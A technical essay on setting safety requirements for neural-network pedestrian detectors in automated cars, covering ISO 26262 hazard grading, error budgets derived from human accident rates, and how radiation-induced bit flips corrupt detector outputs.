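*What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) applies the first steps to a self-driving car approaching a row of parked vehicles on a straight city street. A pedestrian is about to step out from between two of them. The hazard is possible injury to a vulnerable road user, the dangerous behaviour is staying in the lane at a speed from which the car can't stop in time, and the hazardous event is the collision. The analysis doesn't mention a neural network. Nolte and colleagues want teams to settle what the car must do before they ask whether a broken sensor, a badly trained network or a gap in the specification could stop the car from doing it.

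Their example stops short of a grade. ISO 26262 derives one from three classes, which Abbaspour and colleagues set out:

| | Lowest class | Highest class | The pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0: no injuries | S3: life-threatening, survival uncertain | S3 |
| Exposure | E1: very low probability | E4: high probability | E4, as a city car passes parked vehicles on most trips |
| Controllability | C0: controllable in general | C3: difficult or impossible to control | Depends on who is driving |

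A table of 36 entries in the standard converts the classes into an ASIL. Adding the three class numbers gives the same results. A total of 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Any lower total is QM, for "quality management", and carries no ASIL requirement.

With an attentive driver who can easily brake (C1), the pedestrian case scores 3 + 4 + 1 = 8, or ASIL B. Analysts could disagree about the exposure class. Cars often pass parked vehicles, but people rarely step out in front of a passing car, and an analyst who grades that rarer situation might choose E3 or E2. Each step down in exposure lowers the ASIL by one grade.

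### When nobody is at the wheel

An error's ASIL can depend heavily on whether someone can correct it. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) describes a pedestrian emergency-braking system for a car with a human driver, built and tested only in simulation. Its developers rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the driver can brake. They rated needless braking as severe and almost uncontrollable, because the driver cannot counteract it. In a driver-assistance system, a false alarm can therefore require a higher ASIL than a miss.

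Without a driver, the controllability grade for a missed pedestrian goes from C1 to C3, which raises the total from 8 to 10, or ASIL D, even though the street and the detector haven't changed. Abbaspour and colleagues expect automation to push some systems into higher ASILs for this reason. A remote assistant doesn't change the grade much, since nobody can answer a query in the second or two before a collision.

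Having a person in the driver's seat doesn't automatically justify a C1 rating either. The operator in Tempe could have braked, but she was looking down for most of the last six seconds. A company that claims good controllability for a supervised car also needs evidence that the person supervising it will pay attention.

### From a safety goal to numbers for the detector

The next step is a safety goal, a top-level requirement on the whole vehicle. For the parked cars, Nolte and colleagues write that the car must prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. The goal contains no number. They then look for what could defeat it and find that the car can't predict what hidden pedestrians will do, because nobody had specified that parts of the street may be hidden. This leads to three requirements:

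- The car's model of its surroundings includes hidden areas.
- The car can respond to road users who may be in them.
- The training data contains hidden areas with labels.

The first two would make a careful car slow down beside parked vans even when its detector reports nobody.

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* goes as far as percentages. When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, the pedestrian detector has to meet these targets:

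- It recognises pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy.
- It misses at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres.
- It gives at most one false alarm per 1,000 images.
- In 99% of five-image sequences, it misses a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image.
- It places pedestrians within 50 centimetres of their true position.
- It processes at least ten images per second.

The distance follows from the time limit, since a car at the system's top speed of 70 km/h covers 78 metres in four seconds. The requirement on sequences does the most for safety, because it limits misses that last. It is also stricter than the 7% limit. If misses were independent and occurred in 7% of images, the chance of two or more in five images would be

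1 − 0.93⁵ − 5 × 0.07 × 0.93⁴ ≈ 4.2%

which is four times the permitted 1%. To meet the sequence requirement, the detector would have to miss a pedestrian in only about 3% of images. Real misses tend to come in runs, which makes the target harder still.

The developers took the 93% from a worked example in AMLAS, a published method for arguing that a learned component is safe, and then checked by experiment that it suited their system. None of these percentages is based on how badly a collision would hurt someone. The ASIL table contains no detection rates, so it couldn't have supplied the 93%. According to Nolte and colleagues, research on how the safety of a whole vehicle relates to its networks' test scores is unfinished.

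A percentage also means little without the conditions in which it must hold. Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, take a requirement that the car identify pedestrians at a crossing from 50 metres and add a list of camera conditions, sorted into five groups. The group for scratches, dirt, impacts and other effects of use has 108 combinations. The other four, which include ageing and poor light, have 72, 36, 12 and 24. Together, the groups would give about 81 million situations, so testers would have to choose which ones matter. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave that choice to future work.

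Requirements can also go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham's *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) is based on 16 interviews with people who develop or research car perception. The interviewees describe written requirements that no longer match what the software does. A team retrains the network or changes a sensor without updating the accuracy thresholds and test plans at the same time.

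### Which standard covers which cause

A car might fail to detect the pedestrian for several reasons, and different standards deal with them.

| Cause of the miss | Standard |
|---|---|
| The camera loses power, or a memory fault corrupts the image | ISO 26262 (malfunctions) |
| All parts work, but nobody specified that a parked van can hide a person | ISO 21448 (harm without a malfunction) |
| All parts work, but the training data has too few half-hidden people | ISO 21448 for the danger on the road; ISO/PAS 8800 for the network and its data |
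| Somebody has put a sticker on the van to fool the network | ISO/SAE 21434 (cybersecurity) |

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is the newest of the four. It covers AI models in road vehicles and defines these models as constructs that produce predictions or inferences without being completely defined by human knowledge. It sets out processes for developing the models and monitoring them after release. Users must supply the vehicle-level safety requirements themselves, so the standard alone doesn't determine how rarely a detector may miss a pedestrian.

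A component with a low grade under ISO 26262 may still need further safety analysis under ISO 21448. Abbaspour and colleagues analysed a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If perception wrongly judges a road suitable, the driver may let go when the car still needs steering. The feature received a QM rating in the hazard analysis because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, the same event was rated S2 and C2, which was enough to require a closer look at the remaining risk. Abbaspour and colleagues argue that AI components with a QM rating often escape thorough safety checks, although they can cause harm while working as designed.

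### Errors that somebody causes on purpose

Hazard analysis assumes that situations on the road arise by chance, but an attacker can create them deliberately. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) therefore combines hazard analysis with the security analysis of ISO/SAE 21434, which grades an attack by its impact and feasibility. The paper examines five weaknesses of camera-based neural networks: poor performance in unfamiliar conditions, slow computation, decisions that nobody can explain, physically implausible outputs, and sensitivity to small changes in the input.

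Both the safety and security analyses rate unfamiliar conditions and sensitivity to small changes as serious. One possible attack is a sticker that makes the network mistake a vehicle for empty road. The security analysis rates its impact as high, its feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get close to the vehicle, and the overall risk as high. Slow computation matters more for safety than for security, because an attacker would struggle to exploit it but a late detection can leave the car too little time to brake.

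The ratings depend heavily on whether a driver is assumed to be present. Pavlitska and colleagues rate implausible outputs, such as an obstacle that isn't there, C2 because a driver may be able to regain control. They rate inputs manipulated by an attacker C3 because a car that needs no driver has no one to take over. In a robotaxi, implausible outputs would have to be rated C3 too. They say the ratings are their own judgement and aren't based on incident data, so the analysis is better for finding neglected dangers than for ranking them.

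### Why 10 FIT is not an accuracy target

ISO 26262 sets a numerical target for ASIL D, its strictest grade. Random hardware failures should violate an ASIL D safety goal fewer than ten times in a billion hours of operation (10 FIT, or 10⁻⁸ per hour). If the same limit applied to a robotaxi's detector missing pedestrians, it would allow no more than one miss in 100 million hours.

The target failure rate in ISO 26262 covers random physical faults, such as a broken connection or a corrupted memory cell. Engineers can estimate the rates of these faults from tests and field data on similar parts. The target does not cover a neural network that overlooks half-hidden pedestrians, because that is a design mistake and no part is broken. For design mistakes, the standard sets no failure rate and instead prescribes methods of specification, review and testing that become stricter as the Automotive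 Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) rises.

The units also differ, since one requirement is set per image and FIT counts failures per billion hours. A requirement in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* allows a detector to miss a visible pedestrian in 7% of images. At ten images per second, that is 2,520 misses in an hour, about 250 billion times the rate of 10 FIT. The two figures are compatible because a single missed image rarely violates a safety goal.

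A car could therefore meet the hardware target and still be unfit for the road. Any limit on the network's own errors has to come from a decision about how much harm is acceptable.

### How aviation and spaceflight set their targets

Aviation made such a decision decades ago. For large aircraft, European and US certification guidance says that a failure condition with catastrophic results should have a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. The figure began with accident records, which showed about one serious accident per million flight hours. Aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

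10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The number 100 is arbitrary, according to the guidance. The target applies to the failure of an aircraft function, such as the loss of all pitch control, and a single line of code isn't given a failure rate. Software instead gets a development level based on the effects its failure could have, much like an ASIL.

Uncrewed spaceflight has no common figure like this. NASA classifies software by its use, with crewed spaceflight in class A and uncrewed spacecraft in class B. It separately sets how much risk each mission may take. European space standards put software in category A if its failure could have catastrophic consequences, such as a death, and in category B if its failure could cause the loss of the mission. A network that picks the landing spot for an uncrewed lander would normally fall into category B. The category determines how thoroughly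 engineers must develop and check the software, while each mission has its own target for the chance of success.

Suppose a lander's hazard detection runs for one minute, and the mission accepts a 1% chance that it will cause a crash. That is equivalent to 0.6 failures per hour, or 600 million times the rate aviation allows. The mission's managers could reasonably accept this because the lander flies once and carries nobody, while airliners spend many millions of hours a year in the air with people on board.

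Neither field has a settled way to apply its targets to neural networks. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, have been writing an aviation standard for machine learning, ARP6983/ED-324, since 2019. In August 2025, they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). Unmanned Airspace's *EUROCAE, SAE finalize draft standards for AI-based aeronautical products' development and certification* reports that the committee completed a seventh draft and opened it for comment. It is unclear whether the standard was published on time. EUROCAE lists the standard's supporting information as a draft with a target date of June 2027, so applicants will have to wait for part of the guidance either way.

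The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is working on binding rules and published a proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). EASA describes the proposal as a response to the EU's AI Act that should keep aviation at its current level of safety. According to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), a second proposal would follow in 2026 and apply the general framework to individual fields of aviation. In September 2026, EASA was still presenting the first proposal to other regulators, alongside a concept paper labelled "Proposed Issue 03" (EASA, 2026).

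### A budget of one miss in a trillion images

Aviation's method of dividing up an accident rate is easy to copy for cars. US roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. The rate has been falling, but even a drop of a fifth would hardly change the result. At an average speed of 30 mph, a driver who matches it causes

1.2 ÷ 100,000,000 miles × 30 miles per hour = 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour

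or one death in about 2.8 million hours. Suppose perception errors may account for a tenth of this, leaving the rest for planning, brakes and everything else. If the detector processes ten images per second, or 36,000 an hour, its share for each image is

3.6 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour ÷ 36,000 images per hour = 10⁻¹² per image

If a developer assumed that every misread image would cause a death, the detector could make only one mistake in a trillion images. At 36,000 images an hour, that is one mistake in almost 3,200 years of continuous driving.

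No detector comes near this error budget. In *MTBF Model for AVs*, Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) ran a laser-based detector called PointPillars on 25,200 recorded images. They counted only misses that could lead to a severe or fatal collision, which excluded nearly all of its errors. Seventeen images contained such a miss. That rate, about 7 in 10,000, is almost 700 million times the budget. PointPillars is an academic detector with a recall of around 90%. A robotaxi with several kinds of sensor should do much better, but it is very unlikely to be hundreds of millions of times better.

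### Why the per-image figure is the wrong requirement

A wrong image does not always kill somebody, although the calculation treats it as if it did. A tracker can keep following an object through a short gap in detection, many missed objects are nowhere near the car's path, and another sensor may detect what the network missed. A false alarm also has to last long enough to cause harm. Oboril and colleagues calculate that at 130 km/h, a false detection lasting one second causes a severe rear-end collision only if the car behind is following within 20 metres.

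A pedestrian who steps out appears in perhaps 20 or 30 consecutive images, and the car has to detect her in time to stop, so the 36,000 images aren't separate chances of an accident. It is therefore better to divide the budget by dangerous encounters than by images. In this invented example, the car has one encounter every 100 hours that would end in a collision if it didn't react. One such collision in ten is fatal, and independent safeguards prevent 99% of the collisions that the detector alone would allow.

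| Step | Permitted rate |
|---|---|
| Deaths due to perception | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Divided by 0.01 encounters per hour | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ deaths per encounter |
| Divided by 0.1, the share of collisions that kill | 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ collisions per encounter |
| Divided by 0.01, the share that safeguards fail to prevent | 3.6 × 10⁻³ late detections per encounter |

The detector can now be too late in about one encounter in 280. This is a demanding target for encounters with half-hidden pedestrians, but engineers can work towards it. It allows the same number of deaths as the budget of one error in a trillion images. The last three divisions account for most of the increase in the allowed error rate, so a developer needs good evidence for each. The 99% credited to the safeguard is the most doubtful, because a safeguard that fails in the same conditions as the detector should be credited with much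 less.

Oboril and colleagues made a similar calculation with traffic data. Their formula multiplies the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error causes a collision:

collisions per hour = severe misses per hour × probability of a dangerous situation

They estimated the second factor from drone recordings of German motorways, considering only cars that follow another vehicle. A miss would be dangerous 30.8% of the time at 80 to 100 km/h, but only 11.5% above 130 km/h, where cars less often close in on a slower one. The average is 19.9%. To have no more than one severe collision in a million hours, which is about eight times better than human drivers on these roads, the car can therefore have no more than five severe misses in that time.

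By this formula, PointPillars, with its 17 bad images in 1.4 hours of recordings, would have a severe collision every 0.4 hours. This figure reflects the model's assumptions more than the safety of robotaxis. Oboril and colleagues had no large public dataset for motorway perception, so they used recordings from another source and assumed that every missed vehicle was standing still. They also counted every bad image as a new error, although the 17 images came from only three misses. Counting each miss once gives a collision every 2.3 hours. They built the model to demonstrate a method and plan to include the duration of errors in a later version.

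More seriously, the formula treats perception errors and dangerous situations as independent. This may be roughly right on a clear motorway, but it is wrong between parked cars, because a van that makes the situation dangerous can also hide the pedestrian. Multiplying the two average rates then underestimates the number of collisions.

### The same miss on different roads

One way to avoid such averages is to give each driving condition its own error budget. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) divides driving into eight states, according to whether the car is at an intersection or on open road, is travelling above or below 15 metres per second, and needs to brake. It uses recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between states. Each time the simulated car has to brake, its perception system has a fixed chance of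 initially failing to detect the reason.

When the chance of an oversight was one in 1,000, the car had a 0.1% probability of a serious accident and a 0.12% probability of a minor one within 9,100 hours, a little over a year of non-stop driving. When the chance was one in 10,000, both probabilities were ten times lower. Because the damage from oversights at the same rate depended on speed and place, Popov and colleagues derive an order in which developers should improve perception: fast driving on open road, fast driving at intersections, slow driving at intersections, then slow driving on open road.

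This order shouldn't be applied to pedestrians. The model includes only collisions between cars, and it classes every accident below 15 metres per second (54 km/h) as minor. A car at that speed can easily kill a pedestrian. If the model included pedestrians, slow city streets would probably move up the list, perhaps to the top.

The model also gives reason to question allotting perception a tenth of the budget. In other runs, the car could react wrongly to a hazard it had detected correctly, and even low rates of such planning failures gave a serious-accident probability of 1.2% over the same period. Popov and colleagues note that the two results aren't strictly comparable, because the planning input is a rate and the perception input is a probability. They also assumed several of the values for lack of data. Still, a company that fixes the shares in advance may work on the wrong component.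 It would do better to vary the shares and see which ones change the accident rate.

### As good as which human?

Every budget so far began with human drivers. That is a choice, and the standards don't require it. ISO 26262 defines an unreasonable risk as one that society's moral concepts make unacceptable, which leaves the level open. Abbaspour and colleagues list four principles that developers can use under ISO 21448:

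- The new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. Engineers know this rule by its French abbreviation, GAMAB.
- Its safety benefits must outweigh the new risks it brings, which gives a positive risk balance.
- The developer must reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, even if the system is already safer than a human.
- The system must add very little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group, a principle called minimum endogenous mortality.

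These principles can give opposite verdicts on the same car. In the European railway standard EN 50126, the last one leads to a limit of about one death per 100,000 people per year. Somebody who spends an hour a day in a robotaxi that exactly matches the US death rate would face a yearly risk of roughly 365 × 3.6 × 10⁻⁷, or 13 deaths per 100,000 people. The car would satisfy the first principle and exceed the railway limit thirteen times over. (The comparison is rough, because the road figure includes people outside the car.)

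The main argument for the human standard is that the alternative to automated cars is human driving. If regulators hold back cars that are somewhat safer than people until they are nearly perfect, people will die in crashes that those cars would have avoided. A German government ethics commission, quoted by Oboril and colleagues, similarly held that licensing automated cars is justifiable only if they promise at least some reduction in harm compared with human driving. Oboril and colleagues suggest aiming for cars that are 10 to 100 times better than a human driver.

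"Ten times better" means little until somebody says which human figure it refers to.

| Human benchmark | What it counts | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| US roads, at an average of 30 mph | Deaths | 3.6 × 10⁻⁷ |
| German motorways in 2019, from Oboril and colleagues | Accidents with severe or fatal injuries | 8 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Average German driver, from Popov and colleagues | Accidents | 10⁻⁵ |

The highest rate is almost 28 times the lowest, mainly because the benchmarks count different outcomes. A company could beat the last benchmark by a factor of ten and still kill more people per hour than US drivers do, if enough of its accidents were fatal. Human averages also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, and roads and weather that a robotaxi avoids. Two approaches make the test harder to pass and fairer. Popov and colleagues expect that developers will realistically have to do better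 than good drivers under various conditions, and Nolte and colleagues compare the car with humans only within a similar operational design domain.

An average also doesn't show who gets hurt. Suppose human drivers in a city kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over some period, and robotaxis covering the same distance would kill 25 occupants and 35 pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 40%, so the fleet passes an overall comparison, but 75% more pedestrians die, and they never chose to ride in a robotaxi. Most pedestrians would probably want a separate limit on their own risk, although defenders of the overall comparison can reply that 40 fewer people die.

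ISO 21448 allows such limits, because developers have to break the overall criterion into measurable targets for classes of situations. A regulator could accept average human performance as the minimum for the whole fleet and still require that, beside parked vehicles, near schools and at crossings, the cars do no worse than careful drivers. The detector's required error rate would then depend on the location, and the strictest limit would apply where people are most likely to step into the road.

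## How radiation and hardware faults corrupt a detector

A strict limit on missed pedestrians in places where people step into the road has to cover every cause, including arithmetic errors in the chip that runs the network. Radiation, a well-known cause of these errors, mostly produces soft errors, which temporarily change stored or computed data without damaging the chip.

### From a particle strike to a false object

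Near the ground, most of the particles that disturb chips are neutrons, which form when cosmic rays hit the atmosphere. A neutron has no electric charge, but if it strikes an atomic nucleus in the chip, the collision throws out charged fragments. Their charge can turn a stored 0 into a 1, or a 1 into a 0. In logic circuits, which do the arithmetic, the charge causes a brief voltage pulse. The pulse matters only if it is captured by a flip-flop, a circuit that holds one bit between steps of a calculation.

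A neural network works in layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. Suppose a particle flips one bit of a weight of 0.5. In the common 32-bit format, a number consists of a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits:

value = (−1)^sign × 2^(exponent − 127) × (1 + fraction)

For 0.5, the exponent bits are 01111110, or 126, and the fraction is zero, which gives 2⁻¹. The damage depends on which bit flips.

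| Flipped bit | New value of the weight |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

Flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to 1.7 × 10³⁸. An input of 1 then adds that number to a sum instead of 0.5, which makes the other terms negligible. The next layer uses the huge sum in many of its own results, and the detector may cover the image with false objects or lose real ones. If the input is 2 or more, the product exceeds the largest number the format can hold, and the computer records it as infinity, which software can easily check for.

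For any floating-point number with a magnitude below 2, the highest exponent bit is 0. Most weights are close to zero, so flipping that bit nearly always makes them enormous. Many small chips use 8-bit whole numbers instead, where one flip can shift a weight by at most half the range.

### What one flip does to the detections

Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish three outcomes of a fault:

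- A masked fault has no effect on the output. Many layers replace negative numbers with zero or keep only the largest of several neighbouring numbers, and a wrong value can disappear there.
- A detected unrecoverable error makes the program or the whole computer crash or hang.
- A silent data corruption (SDC) gives a wrong output without a crash or warning. It is tolerable if the detections stay the same and critical if they change.

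In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) measured how often a single bit flip changes what an object detector reports. They injected 50,000 random flips into the weights of three well-known detectors and, in separate runs, into the intermediate values that pass between layers. A flipped weight silently changed the number of misses or false alarms in 1.5% to 4.2% of images, and a flipped intermediate value did so in 0.4% to 1.8%. Most flips did nothing, because only those that made a number much larger had a noticeable effect.

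The few harmful flips did a lot of damage. These are averages over the images that a flipped intermediate value corrupted:

| Detector and test images | False objects added | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3, KITTI street scenes | 36 | 41.3% |
| YOLOv3, Lyft street scenes | 174 | 46.6% |
| RetinaNet, COCO everyday photographs | 33 | 16.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, KITTI street scenes | 0 | 33.3% |

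YOLOv3's average confidence score rose from 0.51 to 0.99 in its corrupted KITTI images, so a higher confidence threshold would discard real objects first and leave the false ones.

Average precision was a poor measure of the danger here too. Bit flips in the weights reduced YOLOv3's score on KITTI from 89.4% to 34.4%, although results changed for only about 3% of the images. Faster R-CNN's score changed by less than 0.1%, yet 0.7% of its images lost about a third of their correct detections on average.

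A tracker can compensate for one bad image, but some faults last longer. Qutub and colleagues simulated worn-out memory cells by fixing single bits at 1 throughout a video of 126 images. They counted a false object as persistent if it occupied roughly the same place in at least 10 of 15 consecutive images (half a second of video). About 3% of these faults in the weights created a persistent false object. When the fault was in a weight's highest exponent bit, 96% did, and the false objects covered more than 81% of the image. A filter that waits for an object to appear in four consecutive images, like the one Schreier and colleagues used, would let these false objects through. A soft error in a stored weight has the same effect until the computer loads a fresh copy of the weight.

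### Beam tests and error-correcting memory

Soft errors are too rare for researchers to wait for, so they put chips in particle beams to cause them. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues tested two NVIDIA graphics processors, the K40 from 2013 and the V100 from 2017, at laboratories in Britain and the United States. The beams delivered 3.5 million neutrons per square centimetre every second, compared with about 13 an hour at sea level. The tests were equivalent to more than 380,000 years of normal operation. The team kept errors below one in 1,000 runs of the network so that two particles would hardly ever disturb the same run.

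The K40 was tested both with its error-correcting code (ECC) on and with it off. ECC stores check bits alongside the data. The usual kind corrects one flipped bit in a group and detects two, but it protects only the memory, not the chip's logic.

| Detector on the K40 | Critical share of silent errors, ECC off | Critical share, ECC on |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv1 | 8% | 61% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5% | 25% |

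With ECC, a larger share of silent errors is critical because ECC mostly removes harmless errors, not because it makes errors more dangerous. Rech puts the number of silent errors about ten times higher without ECC. Of every 1,000 silent errors in YOLOv1 without ECC, 80 would be critical. With ECC, about 100 errors would remain, 61 of them critical. ECC would therefore remove about 900 silent errors, only about 19 of them critical.

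Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues also give a much smaller reduction of 21% for YOLOv1. That would leave 790 errors, 482 of them critical, which is six times as many critical errors as without ECC. Correcting memory should not create critical errors, so Rech's figure is easier to believe. Rech's figure also fits the team's own conclusion that ECC barely reduces critical errors.

The critical errors that remain come mainly from logic circuits. A graphics processor runs its calculations in groups of 32 parallel threads, and one particle striking the circuit that schedules them can corrupt all 32 results. Matrix multiplication, which accounts for 70% to 86% of the operations in these networks, then produces a block of wrong numbers. Such a block is more likely to change a detection than a single slightly wrong number, which a network can often tolerate.

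Crashes were more common than silent errors in every configuration. ECC made crashes up to 30% more frequent, because it stops the program when it finds two flipped bits that it can't correct. A crash is easier to notice than a falsely detected pedestrian, but the chip gives the car no detections until it restarts.

These chips are old, and Rech wrote in 2022 that error rates for processors running such networks had fallen by orders of magnitude in a decade. The absolute rates measured on them are therefore a poor guide to error rates in a current robotaxi. The finding about logic is more relevant to newer chips, which still run thousands of calculations under shared control circuits.

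### What fault injection can and cannot show

A beam test exposes the whole chip to radiation and gives a realistic error rate, but researchers see only the final output and can't tell which circuit failed. In fault injection, researchers change a chosen value in software and follow the error through the layers. This is cheap, but it can change only values that a programmer can access, which excludes those in the scheduler. Because researchers introduce the faults themselves, they can estimate the chance that a fault does harm but not how many faults occur per hour.

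Simulating the circuits themselves gives access to the scheduler, at an enormous cost in time. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues cite an estimate of 480,000 hours, or 55 years, for a simple study of one matrix multiplication. They therefore took error patterns from earlier circuit simulations and injected them into YOLOv3 in software, with 2,000 faults of each of four kinds:

- one flipped bit
- one result replaced by a random number
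- a result in all 32 threads replaced by random numbers
- a result in all 32 threads replaced by zeros

With 32-bit numbers, the mixture caused 8.66 times as many critical errors as the same number of single bit flips, and its share of critical errors was close to that from the beam. With 16-bit numbers, it caused 3.53 times as many. Random numbers in all 32 threads did the most harm, causing critical errors in 50.1% of the 32-bit injections, while zeros affected the output in only 4.0%.

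The factor of 8.66 compares kinds of fault and does not mean that faults happen more often than people thought. The close match with the beam may be partly due to the test images, because the team injected faults only into images that had already produced critical errors in the beam. Even so, studies that use only single flips, such as Qutub and colleagues', probably underestimate the effect of a fault in the logic.

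*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also supports this for permanent faults, such as those from wear. The study used more than three million hours of simulator time to test such faults in an NVIDIA data-centre processor. Flips of a single bit made up less than 40% of the bit-flip errors. About half of all wrong values were zeros, and faults in control circuits often corrupted 20% to 75% of the output of one of the processor's computing blocks. Only 1.01% of wrong values were infinity or "not a number", the code for an invalid result, so a check for those would miss nearly all the wrong values. The test programs did simple arithmetic and contained no neural network, so the study doesn't show how many of these errors would change a detection.

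### Protons and heavy ions in space

Outside the atmosphere, protons and heavy ions (the nuclei of heavier atoms such as iron) strike chips. Many of the protons come from the Sun, and most of the heavy ions from outside the solar system. A heavy ion has a large charge and leaves a dense trail of charge through the chip, so it can flip several neighbouring bits at once or cause permanent damage. Neutron results for a car's processor therefore don't apply to a spacecraft, where the number and mix of faults are different.

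Neutron and heavy-ion tests also differ. Neutrons pass easily through a chip's packaging, but Rech reports that at some laboratories the heavy ions penetrate so little that his group has to remove the chip's lid. The chip may also have to sit in a vacuum chamber, where researchers control it through a network cable.

Spacecraft designers have traditionally used radiation-hardened processors, whose circuits are less prone to radiation-induced errors. These processors cost more to produce and are usually some generations behind commercial chips (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, *ESupNNet*, 2026). Perseverance carries a hardened main computer and the commercial phone-type processor that works out its position.

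A lander in descent is exposed for only a short time. Suppose radiation flips one bit in its network's weights every hour, and 4.2% of flips corrupt a detection, the highest share that Qutub and colleagues found. In a one-minute descent, the chance of a harmful flip is

1/60 × 0.042 ≈ 0.0007

or about 1 in 1,400. That uses up only a small part of a 1% allowance for a crash. The calculation assumes that the computer loads a fresh copy of the weights just before the descent. If it used the copy from launch, the weights could contain every flip from a cruise of several months.

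### How rare a hardware fault has to be

On the road, the exposure lasts for years, and the requirement is much stricter. The rate of harmful errors is a product of two numbers:

harmful errors per hour = faults per hour × share of faults that change the result

In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) estimated this product for a commercial chip and compared it with ASIL D. The Ethos-U55 is a small neural network processor that the chip maker NXP combines with its own processors for uses such as driver monitoring. The team simulated more than two million bit flips for each of three networks.

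The ASIL D limit of 10 FIT applies to a car's whole chip, so the team gave the Ethos-U55 a share in proportion to its area. Its smallest version would take up 12% of a chip like the one in Tesla's self-driving computer. With 0.3 milliseconds for each run of the network, this gives

10 FIT × 0.12 = 1.2 FIT = 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour

1.2 × 10⁻⁹ × 0.0003 s ÷ 3,600 s = 10⁻¹⁶ failures per run

(The paper prints 0.12 FIT for the first step, but only 1.2 leads to its limit of 10⁻¹⁶.)

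All four versions of the chip failed to meet their limits, even though the team assumed that error correction protected the memory. A circuit's size did not reliably predict how many errors it caused. The unit that directs the flow of data was the most sensitive, while another unit of almost the same area caused far fewer errors. Moving from a 16-nanometre to a 7-nanometre manufacturing process cut the error rate to less than a third.

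The result doesn't show that a car with this chip would be dangerous. The chip does not support the usual object detectors, so the team tested two image classifiers and a speech recogniser. For the classifiers, the team counted every change of the top label as a failure, even if the change would not matter on a road.

A rough calculation for a full driving system shows how something very rare can still break the limit. Schmedding, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Aspis*, a method for protecting weights, count about 74 million weights in the main layers of the networks in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. At four bytes each, they fill about 284 megabytes. Tyagi and colleagues use a rate of 50 FIT per megabyte for flip-flops on a 16-nanometre chip. Real memory has a different rate, but if the same figure applied to it,

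284 × 50 ≈ 14,200 FIT, or one flip in about 70,000 hours

14,200 × 1.5% to 4.2% ≈ 210 to 600 FIT of harmful flips

One car running without a break would have a bit flip every eight years and a harmful one every 190 to 540 years. That rate of harmful flips is still 20 to 60 times the ASIL D limit. In a fleet of 5,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, a harmful flip would occur every one to three months.

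### Are hardware faults more dangerous than learned mistakes?

Rahman, Laskar and Li (2024), a University of Iowa group, argue in *Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults on deep learning neural network inference* that a network's hardware faults affect safety more than its own inaccuracy does. They sorted the classes in two public image collections by how a car should react to them. They count mistaking a boy for a girl as harmless, because the car should brake in either case. They count mistaking a boy for a car as safety-critical, but not mistaking a flower for a boy, because that only makes the car overcautious.

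They ran the classifiers normally, then injected random single flips into the outputs of layers. On ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 classes, 6% to 8% of the classifiers' own mistakes were safety-critical, compared with 26% of the mistakes caused by a flip. They report the ratio between these shares as 4.1 for ImageNet and 2.3 for CIFAR-100, a smaller collection.

Both percentages apply only after a mistake has happened. The picture changes when the calculation includes how often that is. The ImageNet classifiers got about 25% of images wrong without any fault, while at most 4% of the injected flips changed the answer:

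own mistakes: 25% × 7% ≈ 1.8% of all images

mistakes from faults: at most 4% × 26% ≈ 1.0% of images with a fault

Even if radiation struck during every image, it would cause fewer safety-critical mistakes than the classifiers make without it, and almost no image has a fault. In the Apollo example, a flip occurs once in 70,000 hours. If each flip stayed in memory for an hour, it would affect one image in 70,000, and learned mistakes would cause more than 100,000 times as many safety-critical errors as radiation. ImageNet classifiers are a poor model of a robotaxi, but a detector would have to be many thousands of times better than they are before radiation caused more of these errors than learned mistakes.

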